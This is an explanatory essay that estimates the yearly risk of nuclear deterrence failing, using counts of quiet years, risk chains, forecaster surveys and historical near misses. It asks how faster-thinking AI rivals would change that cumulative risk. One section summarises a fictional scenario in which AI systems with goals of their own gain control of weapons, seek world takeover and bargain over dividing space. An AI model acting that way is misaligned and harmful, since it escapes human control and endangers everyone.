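# The cumulative risk that deterrence fails between fast-thinking AI systems

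## What a standoff is and how deterrence can fail

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect unacceptable retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it during the Cold War, when each could have destroyed the other, and nuclear-armed states still rely on it. Several writers on the risks of advanced AI have asked whether two or more AI systems could end up in the same position, each able to destroy the others but holding back to avoid retaliation.

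A standoff is a period in which rivals that could destroy each other have reached no settlement, so only deterrence holds them back. It can end in a deterrence failure, which is the start, deliberate or accidental, of the large war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Failure may be unlikely in any given year, but the risk accumulates over a long standoff, and AI systems that think much faster than people might fit a great deal of rivalry into each year. Whether that would shorten a standoff depends on how deterrence works and what makes it fail.

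### What each side needs the other to believe

In the 1950s many Western writers assumed that two sides with hydrogen bombs would deter each other more or less automatically. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), written for the American research institute RAND, argued that they would not. The argument depends on the difference between a first strike, which opens the war and can cripple the rival's forces, and a second strike, which the victim can still deliver afterwards. A side whose bombers would be destroyed on their runways can strike first but cannot retaliate, even if its arsenal is large.

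The journalist Richard Rovere suggested that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make attack a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter calculated that even with the bombers at ten separate sites, in very strong shelters, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack aimed at it was around one in a million. To deter, a force must do six things: run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and transmit the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation. The attacker can take its time studying all six and strike when the force's weakest point is at its worst. Some of these requirements also conflict. Keeping more armed bombers in the air helps them survive a first strike but raises the risk of a peacetime accident.

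The ability to strike back deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes in it. An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) gave the enemy's understanding the same importance as the weapons themselves, and quoted President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which called for "making clear to any potential aggressor" that enough forces would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable loss.

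Deterrence can also fail because of what each side believes about the other. If one side suspects that the other may strike first, it has a reason to strike first itself. The other side can work this out, which gives it more reason to strike, and this in turn strengthens the first side's reason. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether fear could build up this way between two rational players who fully understood the process. The usual remedy is to put weapons where a first strike cannot reach them, in hardened silos or on submarines at sea, so that neither side gains much by going first or has much reason to suspect that the other wants to.

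Advanced AI could undo the remedy. An article in Lawfare calls this the most important strategic question about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work). If one power's AI could disable another's arsenal, that power could threaten nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. The same worry applies to AI systems that deter each other directly. An AI system's second strike might depend on hidden weapons or hidden copies of itself, and the system would lose that second strike if its rival found them.

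### Four ways to fail

*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a study for the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR, divides the pathways to nuclear war into four types (doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental). Wan prefers these to the common division into deliberate and inadvertent wars because a leader who launches on a false alarm acts both deliberately and by mistake. Wan counts false alarms as accidents. A slightly different grouping works better for the question of speed, because whether a false alarm leads to a launch depends heavily on how long a side has to check it.

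A deliberate attack happens when one side decides that war serves it better than waiting. It may think that it can win, that the retaliation will be bearable, or that it will be weaker later. Wan's doctrinal pathway is a case of this. States publish the conditions under which they would use nuclear weapons but usually leave them vague, so a few people have to judge when the conditions hold. Russia's 2014 doctrine, for instance, allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that puts the existence of the state in jeopardy.

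Miscalculation requires a crisis, a confrontation in which at least one side thinks war may be near. Neither side wants a large war, but each takes a step that it expects the other to tolerate, and one of them is wrong. Wan gives a recent example from February 2019, when a militant group based in Pakistan carried out an attack in Kashmir. The attack led to an Indian incursion into Pakistani airspace and then to a tense confrontation over a captured Indian pilot, but the crisis stopped short of a large war.

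A false alarm is a mistaken sign that the rival has attacked. It leads to war when a side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack, as Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) describe in *Analyzing and reducing the risks of inadvertent nuclear war*. This can happen without a prior dispute, although a dispute makes the alarm easier to believe.

The remaining failures are accidents, in which a malfunction sets off a weapon, and unauthorised actions, in which someone uses one without authority. During the coup attempt of August 1991, eight members of the Soviet government cut Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, and for about 72 hours the Soviet arsenal was outside civilian control. Officers and technical safeguards kept the plotters from using it. The counterpart for AI systems might be a subordinate copy or a human ally acting outside its instructions.

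These kinds of failure can overlap. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. One captain had a torpedo readied. Historians still dispute whether a launch needed an order from Moscow, so a launch could have been classed as either an escalation or an unauthorised act. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett distinguish 14 scenarios in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, based on factors such as whether a state intends a first strike and whether a crisis or a conventional war comes first. For estimating risk, counting each event only once matters more than exactly how the kinds are divided. If the yearly chance of each kind is small, the sum of these chances is close to the yearly chance of failure from any cause.

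### Rival AI systems

A standoff between AI systems first appeared in the literature as an illustration, in Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a 2021 essay for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk. Torges compares it to the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and writes that handling it badly might lead to nuclear war at best, and to something far worse if weapons have advanced by then.

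Torges argues that alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what their developers want, would not remove the danger. In 1962 both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and they came to the brink of it anyway. Torges also doubts that superintelligence would have been enough for Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate well, because some obstacles to a deal have little to do with intelligence.

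Suppose two systems are dividing a territory, and one makes a single offer that the other must accept to avoid war. The other may have committed itself to refusing unfair offers, which is a sensible way to avoid exploitation. If the two have different ideas of fairness, they fight, and being more intelligent would not tell them whose idea is correct. They may also start from different assumptions about each other, so that one makes a sincere threat and the other takes it for a bluff. Torges allows that they might first reason their way to a common standard, but any standard favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over the standard too. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) uses the general term "costly conflict" for such results, where another available outcome would have been better for everyone involved.

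The argument shows that capable and even well-meaning rivals could fail. It gives no indication of how often they would.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much more detailed picture. By late 2027, two AI systems with goals of their own, Agent-4 and the Chinese system Deep-2, have gained influence over conventional weapons in many countries and have begun work on biological ones. Elara-3, an American system loyal to its makers, opposes them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and they expect to fall behind as Elara-3 improves. After an Iranian drone strike on a data centre fails to set off a wider war, they offer it a deal. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps Earth and the last quarter of space for the United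 States and its allies. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal.

Elara-3 advises the White House to negotiate partly because Agent-4 and Deep-2 lack human leaders' fear of retaliation. They expect to become irrelevant if they wait, and they value the prize so highly that they consider it worth risking annihilation. This makes them harder to deter than Khrushchev was. The systems agree on terms within a month, but Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough new chips takes nearly a year. Until then, the deal could collapse at any time. In a note, the AI Futures Project calls both outcomes plausible and hard to choose between, and says it followed the peaceful branch largely because that branch was easier to model.

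*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a version in which human governments are still nominally in charge. States hand border defence to fleets of millions of drones and write their red lines into the software. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it difficult to do so, and trying makes them look weak. This scenario is also fiction, written to show that such a path exists.

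All of this depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that the rivalry lasts, with neither side merging into the other or giving up its aims, though in the AI Futures Project's story Agent-4 and an earlier version of Deep-2 do something close to merging. The second is that the two sides have not yet reached a settlement. The third is that each system can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, an ability they may never develop.

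Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, have a simple model of that last condition. The first powerful AI needs some time to prepare an attack (AT). The second starts later, by a lag (LT), and needs some time to prepare a defence (DT). The first one wins outright if

AT < LT + DT

and otherwise both survive. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, in the same units and with modest uncertainty about each, a single survivor is nearly certain. Change the lag to 15 and the attack time to 30, and its probability falls to about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that attacks will be quicker than defences and quicker than the lag, which would make a standoff the less likely outcome. Greater speed could push the same way: if AI systems plan attacks faster while the lag still depends on how quickly companies build chips and data centres,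 the leader has more time to finish the job.

The case also differs from "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposed arrangement in which states deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage the projects. In that arrangement, governments do the deterring and the immediate target is a project.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose a standoff does form, and that in each year it has a probability p of failing, given that it has not failed already. Statisticians call p a hazard rate; failure rate is the plainer term. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times. What remains is the cumulative probability, the chance of at least one failure over the whole period:

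cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in 85 years is 1 − 0.99⁸⁵, or about 57 percent. This example comes from Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which uses 85 years as the expected lifetime of a child born today. Hellman estimates that the risk of nuclear deterrence failing is on the order of 1 percent a year. He compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin, and insists that "the probability of a nuclear war" is meaningless unless the time period is specified.

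The formula assumes the same risk every year, but the actual risk has varied. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. Hellman still uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. AI systems might settle their differences or grow more dangerous to each other, so using a rate that changes over time could substantially change the result.

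Thinking speed can affect the cumulative risk by changing n. Let a subjective year be a human year's worth of decisions, and let the speed factor, k, be the number of subjective years an AI system goes through in one calendar year. At k = 100, 85 subjective years pass in a little over ten months. The chance of war would reach 57 percent in that time if the 1 percent risk applied to each subjective year, but k would make no difference if it applied to each calendar year. Some dangers probably depend on the number of decisions and others on calendar time, and fast thinking might also help rivals catch an error or reach an agreement.

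In the AI Futures Project's scenario, chip-making takes a year, even though the AI systems can design and run hundreds of tests in a week that would take human researchers months to devise. (Many copies work in parallel, so this measures output more than how fast any one system decides.) At k = 100, rivals who must wait a calendar year for the chips their settlement needs are exposed for a hundred subjective years. If the chance of failure were 1 percent in each subjective year, the chance over the whole wait would be 63 percent.

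There appears to be no published estimate of how often deterrence between AI systems would fail. Torges offers none, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave the probability of persistent conflict open. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses states that deter each other over AI, and says only that eventual escalation is "quite plausible" if the rivals do not reduce their threats. Any estimate for AI systems therefore has to be extrapolated from the nuclear record and its near misses, models of how alarms and crises turn into wars, and experiments in which present-day AI models play the leaders of rival powers.

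## Estimating the yearly risk that nuclear deterrence fails

Nobody can calculate the yearly risk that nuclear deterrence fails by counting past failures, because it has not yet failed. Assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, according to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*. For firmer estimates, researchers count the years without a failure, multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to war, or ask people with a good record of forecasting. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.05 and 2 percent a year. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree and partly because the estimates concern different events.

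### Counting quiet years

Hellman dates the start of nuclear deterrence to 1955 and adds that a slightly different date would not change the argument. By 2026, 71 years had passed without a failure. Dividing zero failures by 71 years gives an estimated yearly risk of zero, but the record is far too short to support that estimate. Even if the true risk were 1 percent a year, there would be a 49 percent chance (0.99⁷¹) of getting through 71 years without a failure.

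Bayesian statistics can avoid this problem. It starts with a prior, a distribution of belief about the yearly risk before looking at the record, and updates it to reflect what happened. For an unknown probability, statisticians often use a prior with two parameters, a and b, which act like counts of failures and quiet years already seen. Lundgren (2013) explains in *What Are the Odds?* that each real failure adds 1 to a, each quiet year adds 1 to b, and the estimated yearly risk is then a/(a + b).

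A uniform prior treats every yearly risk between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, which means setting a and b to 1. After n quiet years the estimate is

1/(n + 2) = 1/73, or about 1.4 percent a year.

The Jeffreys prior, which Lundgren describes as the normal choice when nothing is known about a probability, sets a and b to 0.5. It puts more weight on risks close to 0 or 100 percent. The estimate becomes

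0.5/(n + 1) = 0.5/72, or about 0.7 percent a year.

Over the 71 years since 1955, a uniform prior gives a yearly risk of 1.4 percent, about twice the estimate from a Jeffreys prior. Because the record contains no failures, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, which contributes one imaginary failure if it is uniform and half of one if it is Jeffreys. After 1,000 years without a failure, the estimates would be 0.1 and 0.05 percent, so one would still be double the other. With five failures in 71 years, they would be much closer in relative terms, at 8.2 and 7.6 percent. The starting date matters much less than the prior, since counting from the first Soviet test in 1949 instead of 1955 lowers the uniform estimate only from 1.4 to 1.3 percent.

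Neither prior is obviously right. The uniform prior treats a yearly risk above 50 percent as being as likely as one below it, which hardly anyone would have believed in 1955. Someone who started out very confident in deterrence would choose a smaller a and get a lower estimate, and the record could not prove them wrong.

An upper bound needs no prior. Suppose the expected number of failures over the whole period is N. The chance of seeing none is then about e⁻ᴺ, a formula that physicists also use when a detector has registered no particles. *Late-Night Thoughts About the Significance of a Small Count* uses it to put the limit on N at 2.3 with 90 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence the limit is 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Spread over n years, that gives

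3/n = 3/71, or about 4.2 percent a year.

If the risk had been higher than this in every year, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance. (The exact upper bound is 4.1 percent a year, which 3/n approximates.) There is no matching lower bound, and even a risk of one in a million a year fits the record.

The decades without a nuclear war make a constant risk of 7 percent a year unlikely. That figure is the upper end of the range that Barrett and colleagues published for an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, points out that at this rate a nuclear war would have been 99 percent likely over the 70 years from 1949 to 2019. The chance of escaping it would have been 0.93⁷⁰, or about 1 in 160. The argument works only against a constant rate. Single years could still have been that dangerous or much worse,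 and the argument does not address the objection that only the survivors of a risky history are around to count the years.

The historical record does little to distinguish between yearly risks below the upper bound. The chance of 71 years without a failure of deterrence is 93 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and 49 percent if it is 1 percent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one, although the two figures imply very different risks over the long run.

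Data on conventional wars lead to a similar conclusion. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the wars of 1823 to 2003 with simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes. Most of the simulated histories contain a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, so that peace is weak evidence that nuclear weapons, or anything else, made large wars less likely. The same model gives a 43 percent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years, or a little under 0.6 percent a year.

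The counting formulas also give a full-scale nuclear war the same rate as a single nuclear shot at sea, even though the full-scale war must be rarer. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the count is zero for both.

### Multiplying the steps to war

Engineers often have to estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened, and they do it by studying the steps that would lead to it. Hellman uses the example of the Concorde that crashed in Paris in July 2000. The first two of the four steps that led to the crash were a tyre failure and a punctured fuel tank. Before the crash, Concorde tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who studied these failures could have seen the danger, even though the Concorde had never had a fatal crash and so looked like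 the safest airliner in service.

Hellman applied this to nuclear deterrence in 2008, in what appears to have been the first quantitative risk analysis of the subject. Hellman's course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains the reasoning. Hellman considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, to keep the analysis manageable for one person.

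The chain starts with events that could set off such a crisis. Hellman found three in the 50 years from 1960 to 2010, or 6 percent a year: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so Hellman put the chance of that step at one in three. For the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, Hellman took 10 to 50 percent. The product is

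6 percent × 1/3 × (10 to 50 percent) = 0.2 to 1 percent a year.

This is the risk of a first nuclear shot. For a full-scale war, Hellman added another step, also with a chance of 10 to 50 percent, which lowers the result to 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman calls that range a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba.

The 10 to 50 percent estimate is based on the least data. Hellman drew it from Kennedy, who put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", and from the men who advised him in 1962. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the odds were about 1 in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real fear of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted both views because neither man knew at the time that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against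 an invasion. That is a fair reason to think Bundy's figure is too low, but it does not show by how much. Hellman's later chapter describes the earlier range as 1 to 50 percent. Using 1 percent lowers the bottom of the estimated risk of a first nuclear shot from 0.2 to 0.02 percent a year.

The first two steps look better supported than they are. They multiply three events in 50 years by the one in three that became a crisis, which gives one crisis in 50 years. The number of events cancels out, so the only historical data left in the calculation is the Cuban crisis itself, and a single event in 50 years is statistically compatible with any rate from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year. Choosing Cuba also involves some hindsight. A place picked because it produced the worst crisis of the Cold War will look more dangerous than one picked in advance, so "lower bound" is too strong a term for the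 result. Hellman has since merged the two steps into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and bias.

Hellman now prefers a rougher argument that estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. Ten percent a year is too high, because *Comments on NRC Study* (Hellman, 2020) calculates that the chance of surviving 60 years would have been less than 1 in 500. Hellman argues that 0.1 percent is too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. With one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises like that of 1962, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1 percent, by which Hellman means anything from about 0.3 to 3 percent. Hellman has tried the argument informally on about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that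 10 percent is too high and 0.1 percent too low.

The case against 10 percent is sound, but the case against 0.1 percent is much weaker. A risk of 0.1 percent a year implies a 63 percent chance of war within 1,000 years, so roughly one war would be expected among the fifteen crises in that period. The yearly risk depends on how dangerous each crisis is. Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 becomes a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 percent. If such a crisis occurs every 66 years, a 10 percent chance of war in each gives a yearly risk of 0.15 percent, and a 50 percent chance gives 0.76 percent. For major crises alone to produce a yearly risk of 1 percent, two out of three would have to end in full-scale war. Lesser crises and accidents could supply the rest. Hellman lists half a dozen tense episodes since 2001 but has not estimated how much risk they add. The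 informal poll shows that many people share the intuition, but not that they have evidence for it.

Lundgren's estimate combines the steps that could lead to nuclear war with the record of years without one. It covers 1945 to 2011 and three routes to nuclear war: a crisis that escalates, a mishap that one side mistakes for an attack, and a conventional war between great powers that turns nuclear. For each route, Lundgren sets a prior and then lowers it because no nuclear war occurred.

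For the crisis route, Lundgren averages Kennedy's and Bundy's opinions to get a starting estimate of a 21.3 percent chance that the Cuban crisis would end in nuclear war. Because the crisis passed without a major military attack or a nuclear war, Lundgren uses Bayes's theorem to lower the estimate to 11.5 percent. Lundgren then supposes that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as Cuba. Getting through those as well lowers the estimate to 7.5 percent for each of the two "Cubas", or 14.3 percent for the two combined.

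Mishaps contribute more, at 34.9 percent over the Cold War. Together with crises they give a 44.3 percent chance of nuclear war in 44 years, equivalent to 1.3 percent a year. Lundgren calls this the incurred risk, because it takes the crises and mishaps that actually occurred as given. The expected risk also allows for worse luck in how many there were and when they came, and it adds the conventional-war route. It comes to 60.9 percent, or 2.1 percent a year. (Lundgren assigns all the risk to the Cold War. Spread over the full 66 years, the same total is 1.4 percent a year.)

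Lundgren assumes that after the mid-1970s both sides were under pressure to launch on warning (before the incoming missiles landed), which left leaders fifteen minutes or less to judge an alarm. In this model, a crisis like the one in 1962 carried a 14 percent risk of nuclear war before the mid-1970s and would have carried a 37 percent risk after that, though no such crisis occurred. These percentages depend on Lundgren's guesses about how often leaders would believe an alarm and act on it, so they illustrate the effect of short decision times but don't measure it.

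Guesses of this kind also affect the total. Lundgren halved or doubled each of the seven main inputs behind the 44.3 percent. The chance of war during the Cold War fell to 7.3 percent when every change was optimistic and rose to 91.2 percent when every change was pessimistic. These correspond to yearly risks of about 0.2 and 5.4 percent. Leaving out a single Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, lowers the mishap risk from 34.9 to 14.6 percent.

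### Asking forecasters

Both calculations depend on a judgment, either about which prior to use or about the odds that a crisis turns nuclear. Another approach is to ask many people for their judgment directly. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ran the largest survey of this kind. They questioned 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments or had shown equivalent skill. The typical participant spent nine hours on the questions.

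The main question was whether, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 5 percent chance, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and a sample of the American public 10 percent. Over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, the formula for cumulative probability converts these forecasts to yearly risks of about 0.24 percent for the experts, 0.05 percent for the superforecasters and 0.5 percent for the public.

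The constant rate used here is a simplification, because the forecasters expected the risk to vary with events. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of a catastrophe. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk.

It is hard to say how far to trust these numbers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions settled within six months. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied much longer horizons, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that could all be checked by 2022. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance, they chose questions about slow-moving matters with known causes, such as national borders and which states have nuclear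 weapons. Skill at those questions may not carry over to predicting the outbreak of a nuclear war. No one can score the 2045 forecasts for a long time, so in the meantime Williams and colleagues also scored participants on how well they predicted the experts' median answers. They cite research in which this method produced forecasts as accurate as those from people rewarded for being right, but it could also reward people for knowing what their colleagues think.

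The same gap between experts and superforecasters appeared earlier, in a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival. There, 12 specialists put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 percent, and 88 superforecasters put it at 0.5 percent. The specialists were more pessimistic across the tournament's questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts. So the disagreement does not seem to come from one group lacking facts that the other had. Specialists may know about dangers that generalists overlook, or people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become specialists in it.

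Older surveys gave higher figures. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts estimated a 29 percent chance of nuclear use in combat within 50 years, or about 0.7 percent a year. In 2005, 79 specialists in proliferation and national security estimated a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 percent a year. No attack occurred in those ten years, but this is only slight evidence against the 2005 estimate, because an event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Both surveys also covered nuclear attacks much smaller than a war that kills 10 million people.

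Forecasts for 2022 varied greatly with the event being forecast. After Russia invaded Ukraine, professional forecasters working for the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 percent, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) recounts that American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. These figures are compatible because the 50 percent covers any use of a nuclear weapon and applies only if Crimea is threatened.

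The 2024 survey seems to be the latest of its size. An article based on it, discussed at a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2025, has the same medians of 5 and 1 percent. No journal appears to have published the article yet, and there is no sign of a second round of forecasts.

### Which rate to use for a standoff

The estimates become easier to compare with their events written out beside them.

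| Estimate | Event | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet years 1955–2026, Jeffreys prior | Any nuclear use in war | 0.7% |
| Quiet years 1955–2026, uniform prior | Any nuclear use in war | 1.4% |
| Quiet years 1955–2026, 95% upper bound | Any nuclear use in war | 4.2% |
| Hellman, 2008 chain | First nuclear use in a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% |
| Hellman, 2008 chain with added step | Full-scale nuclear war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
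| Hellman, nearest power of ten | Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | about 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Lundgren, incurred risk | Nuclear war from crises or mishaps, Cold War | 1.3% |
| Lundgren, expected risk | The same, plus conventional wars that turn nuclear | 2.1% |
| Metaculus forecasters | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million by 2045 | 0.24% |
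| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million by 2045 | 0.05% |

None of these events matches deterrence failure exactly, though the full-scale war in Hellman's figures comes closest. The counts of quiet years and Hellman's figure for first use include smaller events, so they probably overestimate the risk. The 2045 forecasts could miss a large war that killed fewer than 10 million people, but they also include wars between any nuclear-armed states.

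Williams and colleagues asked about five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and between China and the United States, and participants spread the risk fairly evenly among them. For a standoff between two rivals, dividing by five reduces the experts' estimate from 0.24 percent a year to about 0.05 percent, and the superforecasters' to about 0.01 percent. But the Cold War, an unusually dangerous rivalry between two powers, may be a better model for two AI systems with no settlement than today's average pair of nuclear states.

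A reasonable range for a two-sided standoff is therefore 0.05 to 2 percent a year. The low end is the experts' figure for a single pair, and the high end is close to Lundgren's expected risk for the Cold War. The record doesn't rule out lower rates, but a constant rate above about 4 percent is hard to reconcile with 71 years without a failure. The middle of the range, taken as the geometric mean of its ends, is roughly 0.3 percent. Over the 85-year lifetime Hellman uses, the cumulative probability of failure would be about 4 percent at the low end, 23 percent in the middle and 82 percent at the high end.

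## What near misses show about that risk

A near miss is an event that went partway along a path to war and stopped. Near misses are the best evidence of what happens partway along those paths, so they might narrow a range as wide as 0.05 to 2 percent a year. Using them requires working out what went wrong each time and what prevented war, and historians often disagree about both.

### Five incidents

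On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October one of them, B-59, had to surface among American warships to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, used Soviet submariners' recollections to reconstruct what happened next.

The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells past the boat. Savitsky, blinded by the lights, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans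 were signalling and not attacking. He called the captain back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

This version comes largely from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines and did not see the exchange. In a 1997 talk about that night, Arkhipov described the dive only as something a captain might have ordered, and mentioned neither the nuclear torpedo nor his own part. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit, remembered events in a different order, in an account recorded in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). According to Orlov, Savitsky raged that he would sink the American ships, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Ketov places the outburst after the submarine had surfaced. Baum and colleagues also cite a reading in which B-59 was never close to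 launching.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, as the Union of Concerned Scientists recounts. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders assessing the threat decided against retaliation. According to an official report in the National Security Archive's collection, a test attack scenario had got into the live warning system by mistake. The alarm was hard to dismiss because it had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The independent check worked, but American forces had moved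 closer to launching before it was complete, and Moscow complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellite warning system reported a handful of missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had reason to distrust the report. He spent most of his working time on the system's software, and it had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. Ground radar, which Physics Today describes as more reliable than the satellites, showed nothing unusual, and Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm.

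Petrov had no power to start a nuclear war, although popular accounts credit him with preventing one. There were at least three levels of command between him and any decision to launch. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. If so, the alarm was much less dangerous than Lundgren assumed in the estimate described earlier, where it accounts for more than half of the risk from mishaps.

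On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had sent advance notice, but it never reached the Russian military, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A Lost Communiqué*. According to EUCOM, the US military's European command, the rocket climbed to 1,453 kilometres through a corridor that runs from the American missile silos in North Dakota to Moscow. Russian systems took it for a missile, although no sensor had malfunctioned, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

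A former CIA official called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) casts doubt on that, because several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, indicate that officials in Moscow quickly recognized the mistake. Relations with Washington were also far better than in 1983, which would have made a surprise attack seem less plausible.

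The most recent of the five was a crisis that began in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. Pakistan hit back, and a ceasefire took hold on 10 May. Bunn describes the clash as the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. Pakistan credited American mediation for the ceasefire, while India said that the two militaries had arranged it directly. It is unclear from the public record how close either side came to using nuclear weapons. Russia's war on Ukraine in 2022 is even harder to count as a near miss, since the American estimate of 50 percent applied only if Crimea was threatened.

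### Turning a near miss into a number

Hellman compares near misses to tyre bursts that did not bring down a Concorde. Both show how often the first steps of an accident occur. Estimating the risk of the accident itself also requires estimating the chance that the remaining steps would follow.

Hellman suggests a chance of about 25 percent that B-59 would have used its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. This estimate relies on an account in which the captain ordered the torpedo armed. If the order never left the tower, 25 percent is probably too high. In a 1999 confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo, an American general gave an order that risked combat with Russian troops, and a British general refused it, reportedly saying "I'm not starting World War III for you." Hellman similarly puts the chance that the British general would have agreed at roughly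 50 percent, because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking.

Two people are too small a sample to support either figure. Both figures also cover only one step toward war. A nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer might not have led to a large war, and obeying the order at Pristina might not have led even to a skirmish.

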